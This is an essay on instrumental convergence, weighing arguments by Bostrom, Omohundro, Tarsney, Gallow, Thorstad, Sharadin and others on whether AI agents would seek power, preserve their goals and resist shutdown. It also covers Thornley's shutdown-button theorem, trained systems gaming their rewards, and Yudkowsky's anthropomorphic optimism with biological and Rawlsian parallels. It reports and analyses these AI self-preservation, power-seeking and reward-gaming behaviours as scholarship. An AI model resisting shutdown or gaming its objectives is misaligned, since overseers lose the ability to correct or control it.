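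Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. He accepts that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, because an agent might be overwhelmingly averse to any given act. But he suspects that weak and strict convergence could survive, since someone who doesn't know the agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. The figures in the table are consistent with this. In the last three rows, adding preferences about demolition makes the agent less likely to choose survival, but survival is still the more probable choice.

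A survivor may also be unable to reproduce the results of its destruction for more ordinary reasons. Its owners might keep guarding it, or its rivals might keep preparing for a fight, even if it did nothing. Or a successor might have abilities that it lacks. Suppose a new machine would paint the room green after the old one was demolished, and the old machine has no green paint. If the old machine cares only about colour, it still survives with probability 3/4, because only the quarter of random agents that like green best would choose demolition. Survival no longer includes everything that demolition offers. It still offers more power by permuted inclusion, but that guarantees only weak convergence.

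The case for survival is weaker still if the survivor has little control. Suppose, as in the earlier choice among three buttons, that demolition has one certain result and the survivor can only choose between two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes. The machine then chooses to survive with a probability of about 63 per cent. If each of the survivor's options instead spread the probability over a huge number of outcomes, those options would all have close to average expected utility, and the probability would fall to about 50 per cent. Survival doesn't rank above demolition in either case under any of Tarsney's definitions, because the survivor can't make any outcome certain.

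Gallow writes in his introduction that we shouldn't give better than even odds to a random agent promoting its own survival. This is right if it means only that in some decisions the odds are no better than even. But in decisions where a survivor can choose among several predictable results, his own assumptions imply better than even odds. His more careful conclusion, which Tarsney could accept, is that for most of the values on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them.

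Any stronger prediction needs a description of the agent's circumstances. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who regard the force of convergence arguments as unsettled, consider a hostile environment in which people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. They argue that a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe in these conditions. An agent with poor prospects does have less to lose by taking risks for power. But a better model that replaced it might achieve things it never could, and some agents would prefer to be replaced for that reason.

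## Do agents pursue whatever would be useful to them?

An agent usually has to work for resources, technology and knowledge, and can fail to get them. Gallow gives himself as an example: being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take.

Gallow therefore splits Bostrom's definition of convergence into two theses. The first is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be valuable for an agent to have. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom infers the second from the first, but whether a pursuit is rational also depends on what the agent must give up for it, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could do. Gallow warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" makes the two theses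 easy to confuse. People show that an agent would benefit from having something, say that it "will be incentivised" to get it, and conclude that it will probably try.

Even having more options can be a drawback. Gallow points out that more options take longer to consider, and that an agent with more options than its neighbours may face resentment and competition.

### How a risk of failure changes the odds

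Suppose an agent can take the better of two outcomes now, or first gather resources and then take the best of four others. Its utilities for the six outcomes are independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. If gathering always works, it is the better choice for two thirds of random goals, since four of the six outcomes require it.

Now suppose that gathering fails with probability *p*, and that failure is worth 0. The agent gathers only if (1 − *p*) times the utility of the best of the four is greater than the utility of the better of the two. The probability that two such random numbers both fall below a value *x* is *x*², and the square of the best of four averages 2/3. So the share of random goals that favour gathering is

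(2/3) × (1 − *p*)².

The share is 54 per cent when the risk is 10 per cent, half when the risk is about 13 per cent, and 37.5 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Even if gathering gave the agent an unlimited number of new outcomes, gathering would be the worse choice for most random goals once the risk passed 29 per cent.

The table also includes two variations. In one, gathering adds two outcomes, and the agent can still choose the original two. In the other, the agent starts with ten outcomes and gathering leads to twenty new ones.

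| Risk of failure | Two now, four new ones later | Two now, the same two and two more later | Ten now, twenty new ones later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% | 67% |
| 1% | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 40.5% | 23% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 28% | 4% |

Gathering offers more power by inclusion, in Tarsney's sense, when it is certain to work and the agent keeps its original options. The 75 per cent consists of the half of random agents that like one of the two additions best, plus half of the rest, which are indifferent. But if there is even the slightest risk of failure, the indifferent agents have a reason to take what they already have. The share of agents that gather then falls to just below half, even though their goals are the same.

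The last column shows how much the result depends on the agent's starting position. An agent that can choose among ten outcomes probably has a good one already, so it has little to gain from more options and a lot to lose. For most random goals, doubling the number of options is worth a 10 per cent risk to an agent that starts with two, but not to one that starts with ten.

These figures depend on failure being as bad as the worst possible outcome. If a failed attempt returned the agent to its original choice, every agent that preferred the best of the new outcomes would try to gather, however small its chance of success. A failed search for an unused generator may return the agent to its original choice, but a failed attempt to steal one from a guarded building would not.

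Some people reply to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for people. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as delay, or damage to things the agent cares about. But greater skill can also lower the probability of failure, whatever the agent wants. In the example, an agent that could reduce its risk of failure from 25 to 1 per cent would go from probably not gathering to probably gathering. The reply therefore supports convergence for very capable agents, but only where failure is the main deterrent.

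### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad also separates usefulness from pursuit, and adds a third claim about how far the pursuit would go:

- **Goal realization:** some values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

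Thorstad could use more money for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money to some degree, since he hopes to receive his monthly salary. Very few people rob banks for money, and even fewer seek control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks people don't seek such control partly because most of them wouldn't enjoy ruling the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

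One could correctly answer that an agent's utility function already includes everything it wants, so a bank robbery that violates Thorstad's principles doesn't serve his final goal at all. But this makes goal realization harder to establish. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an advocate would have to show that survival helps with an agent's whole set of goals, not just one of them, and explain how the agent weighs them against each other. If a machine wants to make paperclips and also to respect its owner's wishes, being switched off would end its paperclip production, but resisting might be worse by its own standards.

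A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses in the same paper, gives conditions under which a preference leads to an action. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, or make it more or less likely that somebody will press it. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One of the proof's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

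For example, suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 4. There is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press its shutdown button, which the agent can reduce to 10 per cent by interfering. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and interfering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. But if the agent dislikes interference enough to subtract 3 from its utility, interfering is worth only 6.4, so it leaves the button alone even though it would still rather carry on than shut down.

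Thorstad compares this to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked, even though it would prefer to eat it, other things being equal. An agent that prefers to stay on might similarly shut down when asked. Whether AI systems will behave this way depends on how people train them, so the comparison isn't a reason to expect obedience from an agent with unknown goals. But it does mean that a preference for survival isn't enough to predict that an agent will resist shutdown.

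### From some power to catastrophe

Catastrophic goal pursuit is harder to establish than ordinary goal pursuit, because an existential catastrophe would frustrate many final goals. An agent that wants to cure patients or entertain children needs people to exist. One could assume that the agent places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh a catastrophe. Thorstad objects that these are strong assumptions that don't follow from the claim that survival is useful for a wide range of goals.

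Their defenders usually argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that these agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. But misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad's example is a system that values green-tea drinking slightly too much, which would be misaligned but hardly a threat. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or want something else so much that they could get enough of it to outweigh that harm by their own standards.

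Training can produce the wrong goals. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples depend largely on the systems being very simple, and that a system that understands human instructions and morality well is less likely to make disastrous versions of these mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

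That answer is weak evidence, because a system can know why people would object to a plan and still give their objections no weight when it acts. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling them so. His examples show that a wrong goal need not be catastrophic, but they don't establish how often it would be.

Rory Svarc raises a similar challenge, arguing that agents may want some power without wanting it enough to destroy their rivals, just as countries with conflicting goals usually don't annihilate each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to superintelligent AI systems. Countries restrain each other because each could seriously damage the other, and humanity might be unable to threaten a much more powerful AI system in this way. They are also considering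 a period of thousands of years, over which even conflict between countries carries a serious risk of extinction.

They then divide the risk into three questions: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation at some point, how likely people are to be treating it very badly at that time, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If the answers were, for illustration, 60, 25 and 20 per cent, the combined probability would be 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues say this is enough for their argument, because they use convergence only to take a few percentage points off the probability that people will succeed in aligning AI.

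This defends a much more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks, since it doesn't require most possible agents to want catastrophic amounts of power. A small probability of disaster can still matter a great deal. But the estimate now depends on judgments about particular AI systems and how people will treat them. Convergence is part of the answer to the first question and has little bearing on the other two.

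### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Bostrom writes that convergent values would "increase the chances" of an agent's goal being realised, but he doesn't say what he is comparing those chances with. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this omission undermines the case for dangerous convergence. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. To show that almost every superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, Bostrom therefore needs the premise that doing so promotes almost any goal. Sharadin accepts that the premise seems obvious, but he doesn't want intuition to settle a question with such serious consequences.

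According to probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it above some baseline. Sharadin tests three baselines on a job applicant called Artie:

- **Doing nothing.** Artie will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing.
- **Not doing the action in question.** Artie can secure the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees success, but it is no better than what Artie would otherwise have done, so it doesn't count as promoting the goal.
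- **The probability just before the action.** Artie now has the job and wants tenure. Because Artie will probably publish regularly, the chance of tenure is already about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would give a 75 per cent chance, so it counts as working against the goal, even though never publishing would give only a 0.1 per cent chance.

Sharadin proposes dropping the single baseline and comparing actions with each other. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Instrumental reasons then become comparative too, which matters for claims that sound alarming. Sharadin imagines the claim that a man, Brett, has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are. If this means only that eating people would serve his goals better than eating poison, it is worrying only if Brett will have to choose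 between the two.

The same test applies to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent that situation by giving every agent, including AI systems, a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more dangerous, since moderate amounts might be compatible with human safety. But that reason isn't convergent, because some goals don't benefit from the extra resources. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with a fortune.

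The alternative is a fit-based account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to its goal. Owning many computers doesn't, because computers aren't part of the goal. So on this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal involves extreme resources, and Bostrom's premise is false.

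This last result proves little, because the same reasoning excludes ordinary means. A man with no money who earns a dollar on his way to buy gum has no more gum after earning it, but he surely had a reason to earn the dollar. Sharadin notes that supporters of the fit-based account usually combine it with a probabilistic one to allow for such cases. That again raises the question of which actions to compare.

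The comparative account is more useful, but expected utility theory already compares options in this way, so Gallow and Tarsney can prove their theorems without a separate theory of promotion. Sharadin adds a reminder to name the alternative against which an option is compared. If an agent can choose only between an extreme amount of resources and none, almost every goal may favour the extreme. If a moderate amount is also available, the answer depends on how many goals would benefit from more.

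Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, which more resources would always help an agent achieve. Sharadin has two replies. First, if only these goals are dangerous, Bostrom has to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have them, which he can't do while claiming to know nothing about their goals. Second, even if an agent with an open-ended goal would be better off having extreme resources, it might do better by pursuing a moderate amount, because going after extreme resources is usually harder and can fail in more disastrous ways.

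Bostrom could answer the first reply with his example of an agent that has a modest goal but can still use unlimited resources, because it keeps checking its 32 paperclips to become slightly more certain that it has met its goal. But an agent that cares about such small gains must also consider small risks. Expanding its operations might attract attention, start a conflict or waste materials it needs, and any of these could reduce its chances of success by more than another check would raise them. Sharadin's second reply is therefore more damaging. It applies to both kinds of goals, and a defender can answer it only by describing a situation in which extreme resources are safe to acquire.

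### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation might seem to avoid these difficulties, since an agent can often keep its goals by doing nothing. Omohundro argued that agents would preserve their goals because they use their present goals to judge any proposed change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* goes further, claiming that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it expects to alter the function.

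In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to pursue whatever would be useful to them. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows he must press a certain button to do it. If he intends to press the button, his intentions fit together, however terrible his end is. Arguments for convergence rely only on means-rationality, because they allow an agent to have almost any final goal.

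An agent can also avoid a conflict between its means and its ends by giving up the end. In *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, Way (2010) defends a version of the view that rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. On this view, the madman could satisfy the requirement by pressing the button or by abandoning the war.

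Southan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to goals that change over time. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational, because she refused no cake while she had the goal, and when she did refuse it, she wasn't failing to take the means to any goal she still had.

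They claim only that an agent does not violate means-rationality by giving up a goal. They don't predict that agents will do so, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. A person who gives up a goal might still be making a mistake if doing so leaves her worse off, but an AI system might have no well-being to lose.

The obvious objection is that Ronya can foresee on Monday what will happen on Tuesday. If she arranged on Monday to be locked in a room on Tuesday so that nobody could offer her cake, she would be undermining a goal she still had. Dropping the goal has the same effect on how much cake she eats. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to eating the cake, and she knowingly rejects that means on Monday night.

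Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. If Ronya is locked in a room, she still wants cake and can't get it. If she drops the goal instead, she misses out on cake only after she has stopped wanting it, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time.

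This answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because someone can be irrational before anything goes wrong. A traveller who throws away his only ticket the night before a flight is already irrational, since he still wants to travel and knows he needs the ticket. On Monday night, Ronya also rejects something she needs for a goal she still has, so the fact that nothing fails later doesn't show that she is rational.

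Whether she has made a mistake depends on what her goal is. If she wants as few offered cakes as possible to go uneaten, abandoning the goal leads to one more uneaten cake. If she wants to avoid refusing cake while she has a goal of eating it, abandoning the goal involves no failure. People have desires of both kinds. A parent wants her child to be safe even if she later stops caring about the child. Someone who plans to eat dessert tomorrow usually wouldn't mind losing the appetite for it.

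The same distinction matters for machines. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and expects to satisfy that goal halfway in each of the next two months, scoring 0.5 a month. After the first month, it could switch its goal to keeping a lamp lit. It would satisfy that goal completely and score 1, but it would make no more paperclips.

| How the machine scores its plans | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Better plan |
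|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, over both months | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Keep |
| By its present goal, over the first month only | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| By whichever goal it has in each month | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Change |

Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind an agent that uses the first method. Such an agent has a reason to keep its goal despite the timing argument. Gallow's random agents, which tended to preserve their desires, also judge every outcome by the desires they start with. But an agent can use either of the other methods and still be excellent at choosing means. An agent that plans only for the first month doesn't care what happens to its goal after that, and one that uses the third method would look for a goal that is easy to satisfy.

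Even an agent that uses the first method wouldn't always protect its goals. Suppose it could guard against the change only by spending the first month building defences. It would make no paperclips that month and score 0.5 in the second, which is no better than making paperclips for the first month and then letting its goal change. Any risk of the defences failing would therefore make building them the worse choice.

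## How do human preferences get into lists of universal values?

In 2008 Roko Mijic, a mathematics graduate student, proposed on his blog that there are "universal instrumental values", such as creativity, that almost any agent would find useful as means. He also thought people should adopt these means as ends, which is a separate question. Yudkowsky replied that some possible mind would refuse to press the green button, but he accepted that, given some weighting over minds, a large majority might press a button that supplied free energy. He also objected that Roko had thought only of candidates that people find appealing, and this objection applies even to the weaker claim about most minds.

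### Cars, rivals and cosmology

Yudkowsky's counterexample was driving a car. By Roko's reasoning, "drive a car" is a good candidate for the list, because a car helps its owner get chocolate, attend dinner parties and buy or manufacture more cars, and every intelligent agent will find travel useful. Yudkowsky guessed that Roko would reject the example because it made him uncomfortable and then look for reasons, instead of applying a rule he had already written down.

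A car is too specific to count as a universal value, since it is useless to an agent on a planet without roads. That objection doesn't apply to the ability to move from place to place. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives movement its own category, though it is at least as easy to defend as creativity.

Yudkowsky's guess about Roko's motives is harder to assess. Omohundro had already listed creativity as a drive in 2007, so Roko may have taken it from him. But Roko said these values interested him because he wanted to formalise the philosophy of transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He later accepted most of Yudkowsky's criticism, and wrote that his proposal had expressed a common transhumanist theme that he might call "techno-worship". Someone who tries to state what a movement admires will probably list admirable things, even if he describes them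 as useful to everyone.

Richard Hollerith made a similar proposal, which he called "goal system zero". It included sending machines out from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light and doing research in physics and cosmology. Better knowledge is useful to many agents, but an agent with rivals nearby might gain more by spying on them than by studying distant galaxies.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a much harsher candidate, which was destroying all other agents whose goals might differ. Rivals use up resources and interfere with plans, so it is easy to argue that almost any agent would be better off without them. The commenter bet that Roko had never considered this. Another commenter replied that destroying everyone else looks useful only to someone who ignores how much effort it takes. Animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species, because they usually have more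 productive things to do.

This reply works well for animals, whose rivals are about as strong as they are. A much stronger agent could destroy its rivals more easily, though it would lose anything it could have gained by trading with them. In either case, anyone who counts the drawbacks of war should also count those of attractive candidates such as creative work, which takes time and often fails.

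A critic named Carl had raised a related problem on Roko's blog. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, and another wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself, and each might prefer that agents had less power in total if this helped its own side. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. His answer preserves the claim that both agents find power useful, but it also makes their goals look more compatible than they are. Both want to "acquire resources", but each wants the resources for itself and would rather the other had none.

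### Suspicions about Omohundro's list

Another commenter made the same accusation against Omohundro, whose drives he found plausible but essentially human. He suspected that human assumptions had entered through microeconomics, which Omohundro uses to derive the drives, and he saw nothing in the paper about the vast range of possible minds.

A defender of Omohundro replied that the theory allows any utility function, and asked what more the critic could want. He accepted that designers could prevent some of the drives. For example, a machine built to want to turn itself off in 2100 wouldn't expand indefinitely. The economic theory also doesn't describe people exactly, since they only roughly resemble its rational agents.

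The defender is right that Omohundro's arguments don't start from human wants. The chess robot would have a reason to avoid being unplugged even if no human had ever feared death. But the theory allows every utility function, so people have to choose which ones to consider. The defender chose a chess program, a paperclip maximiser and a share-price maximiser. All three have goals that an agent can keep pursuing for as long as it exists, and more resources usually help. Human habits of thought could therefore affect the conclusion through the choice of examples, even if the theory itself is neutral.

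The resemblance between Omohundro's drives and human ones is weak evidence of projection. As another commenter pointed out, most of the things that people instinctively want for their own sake, such as food, health and social status, were originally means to reproduction, since ancestors who wanted them tended to leave more descendants. If some means are useful to a wide range of agents, we should expect evolution to have given humans a liking for many of them, so the drives would overlap even if nobody had projected anything.

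The critic also predicted that a sentient machine would see through its goals by examining itself, as people do in Buddhist meditation, and would turn out more benign than most humans could believe. He argued that such a machine would not carry the evolutionary heritage of a struggle for life. That might be a reason to doubt that it would be aggressive, but not to expect it to be kind or detached. Some humans admire detachment from desire, so his alternative to Omohundro's list has the same fault he was criticizing.

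### Anthropomorphic optimism

Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake anthropomorphic optimism in his essay of that name on the website Read the Sequences. He describes the brain as a search process that produces solutions its owner will like. Real problems have too many possible solutions for anyone to consider them all, so an efficient brain doesn't even think of most of the bad ones.

Suppose a tribe expects to run short of food. One member might propose that every couple stop at one child. Other ideas would never occur to her, so she wouldn't have to reject them. For example, everyone could hop on one leg or chew off their own toes, or all couples could have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's children, especially the girls.

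This works well when she is choosing for herself, but it fails when she is predicting a process that has different preferences, or none. An option is good or bad only relative to whatever does the choosing, and the first option another process reaches may be one she would never think of. If she asks herself what that process will do, her brain supplies things she would do, and she predicts one of them.

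Pointing out the mistake may not help. Yudkowsky says that people who are told an AI won't necessarily think as they do rarely start again, and instead find a reason why any AI would have to reason that way. He suggests that this habit comes from politics in early human groups, where people did better if they could persuade others that their preferred policy served everyone's goals. People argue most persuasively for what they believe, so evolution would have favoured sincere belief in such arguments. This history is speculative, but even if it is wrong, people can choose a conclusion for its appeal and then replace a bad argument for it with a better one.

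A list of instrumental values can be biased even if every item on it is correct. Suppose twenty things are useful to most agents, and people find five of them attractive. Someone who writes down the first five that come to mind may list those five and have a sound argument for each. A reader who checks the arguments will find nothing wrong. But because the writer never considered the other fifteen, the list will suggest that agents in general want what people find attractive.

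### Predators that were supposed to hold back

Yudkowsky's main example comes from biology. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Read the Sequences), he writes that before 1966 several serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators would restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. According to Sinervo's lecture notes *Levels of Selection* (1997), Wynne-Edwards reasoned that a group that strips its food supply is likely to die out, while a group whose members limit their reproduction is more likely to survive. Restrained groups should therefore replace the others over time.

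The biologist George Williams and others objected that cheats would ruin such a group. If some foxes have fewer cubs, more rabbits survive, but the cubs of unrestrained foxes eat those rabbits too. The unrestrained foxes leave more descendants, and restraint disappears from the group. It can spread only if its benefits go mainly to other restrained foxes. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

C/B < F,

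where C is the cost to the fox that holds back, B is the benefit to others, and F is the average relatedness between a fox and the neighbours that benefit. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours raise four more between them as a result, F has to be greater than 1/4.

Selection between groups can preserve altruism, but only with difficulty. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruists and selfish individuals coexist when altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. If the groups have 50 members, or altruism reduces fitness by 6 per cent, only the selfish individuals remain.

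Yudkowsky thinks that the biologists started from a beautiful picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. But Wynne-Edwards had a real mechanism in mind and may just have overestimated its strength. Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't rule out this simpler explanation. The case is useful because an experiment artificially created the conditions for group selection.

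### Wade's beetles

In a 1976 paper, the biologist Michael Wade reported breeding flour beetles in separate populations. He ran 48 populations in each treatment, started each population with 16 adults, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. In a control treatment, each population founded its own successor, so selection acted only on individuals within populations.

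The treatments diverged within three or four rounds, and the selected populations at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. The controls themselves shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, because selection among individuals reduced their numbers even without selection among groups.

According to Yudkowsky, selecting for small populations produced adult beetles that ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. He thinks this is obvious in hindsight and that the early group selectionists would have thought of it if they had been trying to make a neutral prediction. Wade's results are more mixed. On average, adults in the populations selected for low numbers ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the controls. This average is misleading because the populations had become small in different ways, and five of the nine traits that Wade measured varied significantly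 among them. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while in others the beetles developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade did not report that the adults ate female larvae in particular.

Later experiments did confirm that cannibalism was important. According to *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000), work by Wade and David McCauley showed that the evolution of population size in these beetles depends on larvae eating eggs. So the main cannibals were larvae, not adults.

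Wade's experiment therefore supports only part of Yudkowsky's story. Someone who imagined only peaceful restraint would have missed the possibility of cannibalism. But laying fewer eggs, which also happened, is close to what the group selectionists had expected. Yudkowsky's version leaves out the milder results and so overstates the contrast with human hopes.

Assuming that the least attractive prediction is usually right would also be a mistake. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes an experiment by the animal breeder William Muir, who tried two ways of breeding hens for egg production. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, production fell, because those hens had succeeded by suppressing the others, and their descendants attacked and killed each other. He got peaceful birds when he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages,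 and production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

Wade selected for a small number of adults, which a population can reach by eating its young. Muir selected for a large number of eggs, which hens can't produce while they are killing each other. To predict either result, one has to ask what would meet the selection criterion. A human observer's feelings about the answer are irrelevant, whether the observer hopes for harmony or takes pride in expecting the worst.

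Selection sometimes produces no response. Baer and colleagues selected tanks of small fish for high or low numbers over six rounds and found no evolutionary change. The two groups ended with averages of about 160 and 143 fish per tank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that this kind of group selection may work only when populations are very small or few individuals migrate between them. So even a complete list of ways to meet a criterion would not guarantee that any of them will occur.

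### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers had a similar dispute 35 years before Yudkowsky's essay, about a list that covered only human beings. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own social position, their talents or what they wanted from life. They therefore couldn't compare societies by how well each would serve their final goals. Rawls's solution was a list of "primary goods", which he described as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

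Rawls's reasoning resembles Bostrom's. He knew that some people, such as members of certain religious groups, might turn out not to want more wealth. He answered that asking for a larger share was still rational, since nobody would have to accept more than they wanted.

In 1973 Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel each argued that Rawls's list of primary goods was less neutral than it looked. Schwartz's *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* describes a socialist who believes that a good life consists in realising oneself through work. Wealth beyond a modest minimum doesn't help this person, who would be worse off in a society preoccupied with getting more of it. Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* that primary goods are more useful to people who pursue individual plans than to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of community, or in a society that works together to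 develop certain human capacities. He concluded that Rawls's theory had a strong individualistic bias.

Rawls's answer that people can refuse extra wealth doesn't meet this objection. Suppose a woman wants to live in a village where people work only as much as they need to and spend the rest of their time together. She can give away her own income, but if her society's rules encourage everyone to earn more, her neighbours will be at work whatever she gives away.

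Tarsney's argument for survival has a similar weakness, because an agent can't always undo the effects of a new option by ignoring it. Schwartz and Nagel found an example in ordinary human life, without inventing a strange mind that hates wealth. Someone who has always lived among people with individual careers and private incomes could easily overlook their case.

They also object that the goods are more useful to some people than to others. Wealth might be of some use to both a banker and a monk, but a society that measures everyone's advantages by wealth will serve the banker better. A list of things that are useful to most agents can hide the same kind of inequality, because it doesn't show how much each agent gains.

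Rawls changed the basis of the list in later work, including *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982). In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he admitted that the original book left it unclear whether the list depended only on facts about human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He chose the moral ideal, and defined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. Such citizens want to develop and use two abilities: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Freedom of conscience belongs on the list because people need it to revise their idea of a good life, even if some of them never want to.

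This makes Rawls's list easier to defend, but he gives up the claim that a rational person would want these things whatever else he wanted. He could do that because he was arguing about how citizens should arrange their society, and could say which ideal of citizenship he had in mind. Someone trying to predict an unknown agent can't choose an ideal for it. If a list of useful things holds only for agents of a certain kind, they need evidence that the agent is of that kind before they can use the list to predict what it will want.

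## How can a proposed universal value be tested for human projection?

A value can appeal to people and also be useful to most agents, so a test for projection has to examine the argument for the value and how someone chose it. The debate about instrumental convergence includes at least six such tests. Yudkowsky and Gallow each explicitly recommended one. The others combine examples that several authors used for different purposes.

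### Fix the criterion before choosing candidates

Yudkowsky faulted Roko for not writing his criterion down in advance. A usable criterion specifies the agents, their situation, the alternative to the candidate value and the share of agents that must prefer the candidate. For example, a value might pass if more than half of agents with random goals would spend a week acquiring it before starting work. The candidate value also needs a definition. "Knowledge" could mean information that changes a decision, or understanding that people enjoy for its own sake, and an argument for the first doesn't support the second. The philosophers Andrews and Huss warn of a similar problem in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*: researchers who write about "friendship" in both baboons and humans, without defining it the same way for each, may imply more than they have found.

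This test exposes exceptions that someone has invented to protect a favourite value, but it can't detect a bias in the criterion itself. For example, someone who admires exploration could write a criterion about agents on uncharted planets and apply it consistently.

### Put unattractive candidates through the same argument

Another test is to replace the favoured value with something dull, silly or repellent, and see whether each step of the argument still works. Yudkowsky substituted driving, a commenter substituted destroying all rival agents, and Gallow substituted birthday candles, which are as sure to be useful as power if neither requires any sacrifice.

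If the substitute passes, either it belongs on the list or the argument also supports values that don't belong there. If it fails, the tester has to check whether the favoured value fails for the same reason. The test can also reveal values missing from the list. For example, shedding waste heat is useful to almost any machine that uses energy, because a machine that can't do it has to stop working. Yet neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives it its own category, perhaps because people don't find it very interesting.

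The test depends on thinking of good substitutes, and it doesn't show whether a surprising success should lengthen the list or discredit the argument.

### Draw goals at random

Someone testing a value may first think of goals like curing diseases, winning games and making paperclips, most of which reward an agent for having more time and materials. Gallow draws the agent's desires at random to avoid this bias. Most of the resulting goals would make no sense to a person, so their appeal can't affect the result.

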